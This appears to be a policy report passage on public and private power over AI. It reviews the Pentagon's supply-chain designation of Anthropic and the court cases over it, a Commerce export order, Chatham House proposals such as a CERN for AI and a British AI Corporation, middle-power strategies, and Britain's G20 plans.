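A company that the armed forces depend on can gain influence over regulation without lobbying. Bego expects governments to face pressure to loosen regulation for companies they consider vital to national security, or even to bail them out. Governments and companies may then feel pushed to remove safeguards and deploy systems too early. This part of her paper is a forecast, and she gives no example of a military contract leading a government to weaken an AI rule.

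Bego has firmer evidence that governments put pressure on companies. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services after the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court. Under China's doctrine of "civil–military fusion", private companies must help modernise the armed forces, and DeepSeek's models already support some Chinese military experiments with autonomous drones. Bego warns that foreign customers may come to see other countries' companies as extensions of their governments too. Companies therefore risk losing trust abroad if they comply with their governments and being punished at home if they refuse.

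### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

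On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. It won in California. Kelley reported in August that a federal judge had found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

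Anthropic lost in Washington on 25 September, when the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit voted two to one to uphold the company's exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model performing national security functions. Middle powers have a similar fear about American suppliers, but the Pentagon, unlike most of them, had other leading models available on its own platform.

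The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Bego had feared a broader outcome in April, when she wrote that the label could stop the government and any company doing business with it from working with Anthropic at all. The ruling didn't force Anthropic to change its terms.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary by the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the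 full court would probably take the case, because the circuit had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. At that point the request was undecided and the exclusion remained in force.

### The Commerce Department's order

The Pentagon had acted mainly as a customer, but the Commerce Department used its authority over exports to issue the June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order affected far more people than the Pentagon's action had, and the suspension reached private companies with no connection to defence.

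This dispute ended quickly. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of its national security concerns, and that Anthropic had worked with the government. The next day, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that both models were expected to return to their users. In September, Axios described Mythos as back in a limited capacity, with added safeguards.

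The order is strong evidence that leading labs are within their home government's reach, but weaker evidence that the US regulates them well. The Commerce Department could take two of the most advanced models off the market and then allow them back after talks with one company, while the US had no mandatory national framework setting out in advance what other labs had to do. This arrangement gives officials great power in an emergency, but it also makes private negotiation more valuable to the companies.

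## What does Chatham House's work propose for rebalancing public and private power?

A government that can build or run AI itself has more bargaining power with companies than one that can only buy or ban their products. Three essays in Krasodomski and colleagues' 2024 collection use roughly this reasoning to propose public alternatives to corporate AI. The less ambitious 2026 paper on middle powers mostly accepts that American and Chinese companies will dominate and advises other countries on how to manage that.

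### A CERN for AI

Elliot Jones asks whether governments could pool money for AI safety research, as European governments did in 1954 to found CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose machines no single country could afford. The computer scientist Gary Marcus and others had already promoted the idea, and Jones assesses it more than he advocates it.

The new body would have its own data centres and researchers. It would produce things companies have little commercial reason to supply, such as tests of how robust a model is, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful bias. Governments would fund it, as CERN's 23 member states fund CERN. To study the most advanced commercial models, it would also need the labs to open up those models and their training data.

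The proposed body would weaken the labs' hold on expertise and computing power. It would give researchers a place outside companies to work on large models, and regulators another source of advice. Jones thinks CERN's constitution could help protect the body from capture. At CERN, each member state has one vote and sends two delegates to the council, one representing its government and one its scientists, and decisions are made by simple majority. One company would find it hard to control such a council, but the labs could still influence the research by choosing what to disclose.

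Jones raises many objections himself. Big scientific projects tend to run late and over budget. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade on CERN's Large Hadron Collider, although an AI centre could grow faster by adding processors in batches. Outside researchers might need copies of a model, which could then spread before anyone had tested it properly. They might also learn less than researchers inside the labs, and some harms appear only once people use a system. Jones concludes that the idea is credible for some safety research but may prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary".

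He also notes that most leading labs are in the US and China, whose rivalry makes it harder to start a new international body than it was in 1954. This may be the most serious obstacle, because governments can buy processors and hire staff, but they cannot study an unreleased model unless the lab grants access or its home government orders it to.

National safety institutes do some of this work on a smaller scale. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an agreement between their institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will share information on the risks of frontier models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. This cooperation is much more limited than a shared laboratory with its own computing power.

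### A British AI Corporation

Brandon Jackson, another contributor to the collection, wants the British state to build AI products. His proposed "British AI Corporation" would have a charter like the BBC's, with a mission to strengthen fairness, honesty and creativity. It would compete with private contractors to build government systems, which would belong to the public. It would pay cultural institutions for their data instead of scraping it from the internet, and build tools that make it easier to switch between companies' models.

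Jackson puts the initial public investment at about £250 million, enough to pay 500 people an average of £100,000 a year for five years. That covers only salaries, so the corporation would also get preferential access to public supercomputers. Later, its funding would come mainly from people and organisations using its products. The initial investment is modest for government technology. Jackson mentions a contract worth up to £330 million for a National Health Service data platform, won by a group of companies led by Palantir.

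He bases the funding model on the early BBC, which took a share of the income from every radio set sold and so had a reason to make programmes that people wanted. The comparison has limits, because the BBC of 1922 was a private company owned by radio manufacturers and became a public corporation only in 1927. It also had no British competitor, whereas an AI corporation would have to win customers from some of the richest companies in the world.

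Income from usage could also conflict with the charter. Jackson wants the corporation to put important public problems ahead of amusing or profitable products, but earning money each time someone uses its software would give it a reason to maximise use. He suggests it could switch off features that reduce fairness or raise their price, which would mean giving up revenue.

Jackson admits that the corporation would need time to experiment and would get some things wrong. He says less about whether the public would trust it. In a poll he cites, 18% of Britons trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly, and only 14% trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. An independent charter might help, though people could still see the corporation as part of the state.

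Britain has since put public money into AI by a different route. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes the government's Sovereign AI unit as working like a venture capital firm, and cites its investment in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Alphabet owns Isomorphic (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so a programme meant to strengthen British sovereignty has backed part of an American technology group. The Carnegie Endowment also names Fractile and OLIX among a growing group of young British AI infrastructure companies, some of which have received public money.

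A public investor can make a profit and keep a promising company in the country for longer. But public investment does not give the state a product of its own, which was the purpose of Jackson's corporation. The company may also eventually sell itself to a foreign buyer, as DeepMind did.

### Open-source AI

Alek Tarkowski, of the European think tank Open Future, wants governments to support AI models that anyone can use and change. He asks for lighter rules for open-source developers, protection for the public stock of text and images that companies use to train their models, and more spending on public research and supercomputers. His proposal needs no single new institution. Most of the money would come from governments, though he also suggests a levy on AI profits to help pay the people who produce the training material.

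Tarkowski sees control over access to AI as the companies' advantage. If every school or small business has to rent AI from the same few companies, those companies decide the price and the permitted uses. Tarkowski acknowledges that building a new model is extremely expensive, but adapting one often costs far less, so an open model lets smaller organisations build on someone else's investment. His main example is BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. More than 1,000 researchers built it and released it in 2022 with open code and documented training data.

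Tarkowski reports the charge that the labs closed their models at least partly to protect their market share. OpenAI began as a non-profit that made openness part of its identity. It at first withheld its GPT-2 model, saying people might use it to produce abusive or deceptive text, and in 2023 it said that its original thinking about openness had been wrong. Mistral started as an open-source lab in 2023 but kept its Mistral Large model closed in early 2024.

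This history fits both the charge and the labs' own explanation, since a company worried about misuse would also keep a powerful model closed. Tarkowski's complaint that OpenAI did not publish even basic documentation for GPT-3 and GPT-4 is stronger evidence of a commercial motive, because outsiders can learn a lot from documentation without being able to run the model. But a detailed account of how a lab trained its model could help a careless competitor copy it.

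He is too quick to dismiss the risks, most of which he calls uncertain and exaggerated. Anthropic could suspend two models for everyone after the US government's order of June 2026, but once an open model's parameters are on thousands of computers, nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

Open models have spread since 2024, and some governments have sponsored models in their own languages, such as Spain's Alia. But a government that uses open source to avoid depending on a model vendor can still depend on the company that runs the cloud.

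### Four pathways for middle powers

In the February 2026 Chatham House paper, Varela Sandoval and colleagues describe four strategies for middle powers: specialize, align, share and hedge. They expect these strategies to take effect over the medium to long term.

A country that specializes tries to become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. In chipmaking, the Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC. The strategy takes a lot of money and a correct guess about which technology will matter. It can also take decades; TSMC has been in business since 1987. Varela Sandoval and colleagues advise governments to audit their supply chains, concentrate investment on one or two strengths and give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers. Governments should then offer those strengths to AI companies in return for guaranteed access to models or compute.

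Few specialists will have a position like ASML's. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years, according to the Bennett School. That would help Vietnamese industry, but customers could still go elsewhere for the other 92%. Where specialization succeeds, a private company holds part of the bargaining power, so the government also comes to depend on a powerful firm at home.

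Aligning means committing to one superpower's technology in return for better access, security and lower costs. The United Arab Emirates did this as the first foreign partner in Stargate. It offered capital, energy and a useful location, and obtained large investments in infrastructure and access to advanced American models. But a junior partner has few options if its patron changes course. It may also have to accept the patron's standards and lose access to the rival superpower's technology.

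Varela Sandoval and colleagues recommend a written agreement that guarantees access and states when either side may suspend it. They also advise a country to bargain with its assets when it aligns, which makes sense because it has less to offer once the data centres are built. An agreement with a company would not be enough, because the June order against Anthropic came from the US government. A useful guarantee would also have to cover export controls.

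Countries can pool their money and buying power. The EU, for example, jointly funds supercomputers and research and has a common AI law. Varela Sandoval and colleagues also mention proposals for an AI version of Airbus, the aircraft maker that European countries formed to compete with dominant manufacturers. They recommend joint infrastructure funds, common purchasing standards and shared research. Members have to trust one another and keep their agreements, which may be easier for a few Nordic or Gulf states than for the whole EU. Varela Sandoval and colleagues do not expect the EU to become a leader in frontier AI.

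Brookings similarly argues that middle powers can preserve some technological choice by acting together, even though none can match the superpowers alone.

Hedging means buying from several suppliers and building domestic systems only where independence matters most. Japan, for example, uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services, works with the domestic company SoftBank on telecommunications, and invests in Japanese-language models for government. Hedging requires skilled staff who can make different companies' products work together. It may also arouse suspicion in Washington, Beijing and Brussels at once, especially in defence. The main recommendation is to require different suppliers' systems to be compatible, and to have money and alternative partners ready in case a supplier withdraws.

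The four strategies affect corporate power differently. Alignment deepens a country's dependence on foreign companies and at best improves the terms. Specialization also mainly improves the terms, because a country with a valuable product to trade still uses other countries' models. Hedging reduces dependence on any one supplier, though the government may still depend on the industry as a whole. Sharing could reduce that wider dependence if countries built and ran systems together, but buying together would only get them a better deal from the same companies.

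Governments can combine the strategies. France and Canada back their own labs, Mistral and Cohere, and could also join shared projects.

### How a government could avoid lock-in

Suppose a ministry wants an AI service to draft replies to people who claim benefits. Two companies each offer it for £10 million a year. The ministry chooses one, and after a few years its records, software and staff training all fit that company's system. Switching to the other company would now cost £15 million.

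Spread over a new five-year contract, that is £3 million a year. The current supplier can therefore raise its price to almost £13 million before the ministry would save money by leaving.

If the ministry follows the advice on hedging, its first contract requires compatibility: records and test cases are kept in formats other companies can read, and the ministry's software can send requests to more than one model. Suppose this adds £1 million a year but cuts the cost of moving to £2.5 million, or £0.5 million a year. The supplier can then charge at most about £10.5 million a year, and the ministry's total cost cannot rise much above £11.5 million a year. If the supplier never raises its price, the ministry has spent £1 million a year on protection it did not need.

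The figures are invented, but they illustrate why officials tend to choose lock-in. The extra £1 million comes out of this year's budget, while the government pays the higher price years later, perhaps under another minister.

Access is a problem as well as price. A second American supplier would help little if Washington restricted both, and the two services may run on the same company's cloud. For essential work, the ministry could keep an open-weight model on its own machines. It would need to test that model regularly on real cases, because the model may give different answers from the usual one on the same claim. Staff would also need to know when to switch.

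### Sovereignty as a product

Most of this advice assumes that governments know what they want from companies, but companies that sell to governments seeking sovereignty can influence what "sovereignty" means. A supplier might offer a data centre inside the country, a model that works in the local language and a promise to keep data there. Each may be worth having, but the supplier may still control the updates and answer to a foreign government.

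Varela Sandoval and colleagues define sovereign AI so broadly that a company could plausibly say almost any large local project fits the definition. They also recommend partnerships with powerful AI companies and investment from them, while warning about those companies' ties to governments.

Bego expects buyers to pay a "sovereignty premium" for trusted suppliers. That would give other suppliers a reason to call their services sovereign without giving up much control, a practice often called "sovereignty washing". Buyers can check for this by asking whether the service would keep running if the supplier withdrew, and whether a foreign government could order the supplier to hand over data or stop work. A local data centre run by an American company could fail both tests, which might be acceptable for a tourism website but would make it a poor choice for military records.

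Bego's advice on teams for geopolitical risk and on preparing to lose a market is meant to help the companies adapt as governments trust foreign technology less. This is useful to the companies and their investors, but her recommendations are not meant to limit corporate power.

### Britain and the middle powers

Much of Chatham House's recent commentary is about whether Britain can organise other countries. The government had already shown interest in April, when the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the US, home to five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

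Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (August 2026) recommends that Britain build "coalitions of the willing" on different subjects, including during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so.

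Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, that Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to use the UK's G20 presidency to seek a global AI deal, with Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

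Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but says Britain needs the support of the US and China. Getting that support is harder than coordinating middle powers, which can buy computing power together or compare safety tests without either superpower's agreement.

A separate Chatham House paper from March 2026 recommends keeping diplomatic back channels open and drafting treaties and agreements before an AI crisis, because leaders will have little time to negotiate once one begins. Britain could use its presidency to prepare such a text even if the superpowers will not commit yet and nobody signs it in 2027. Middle powers could meanwhile start reporting incidents to one another. Independent checks on the most advanced models would be harder to arrange without the US and China, where most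 of the labs that would be checked are based.
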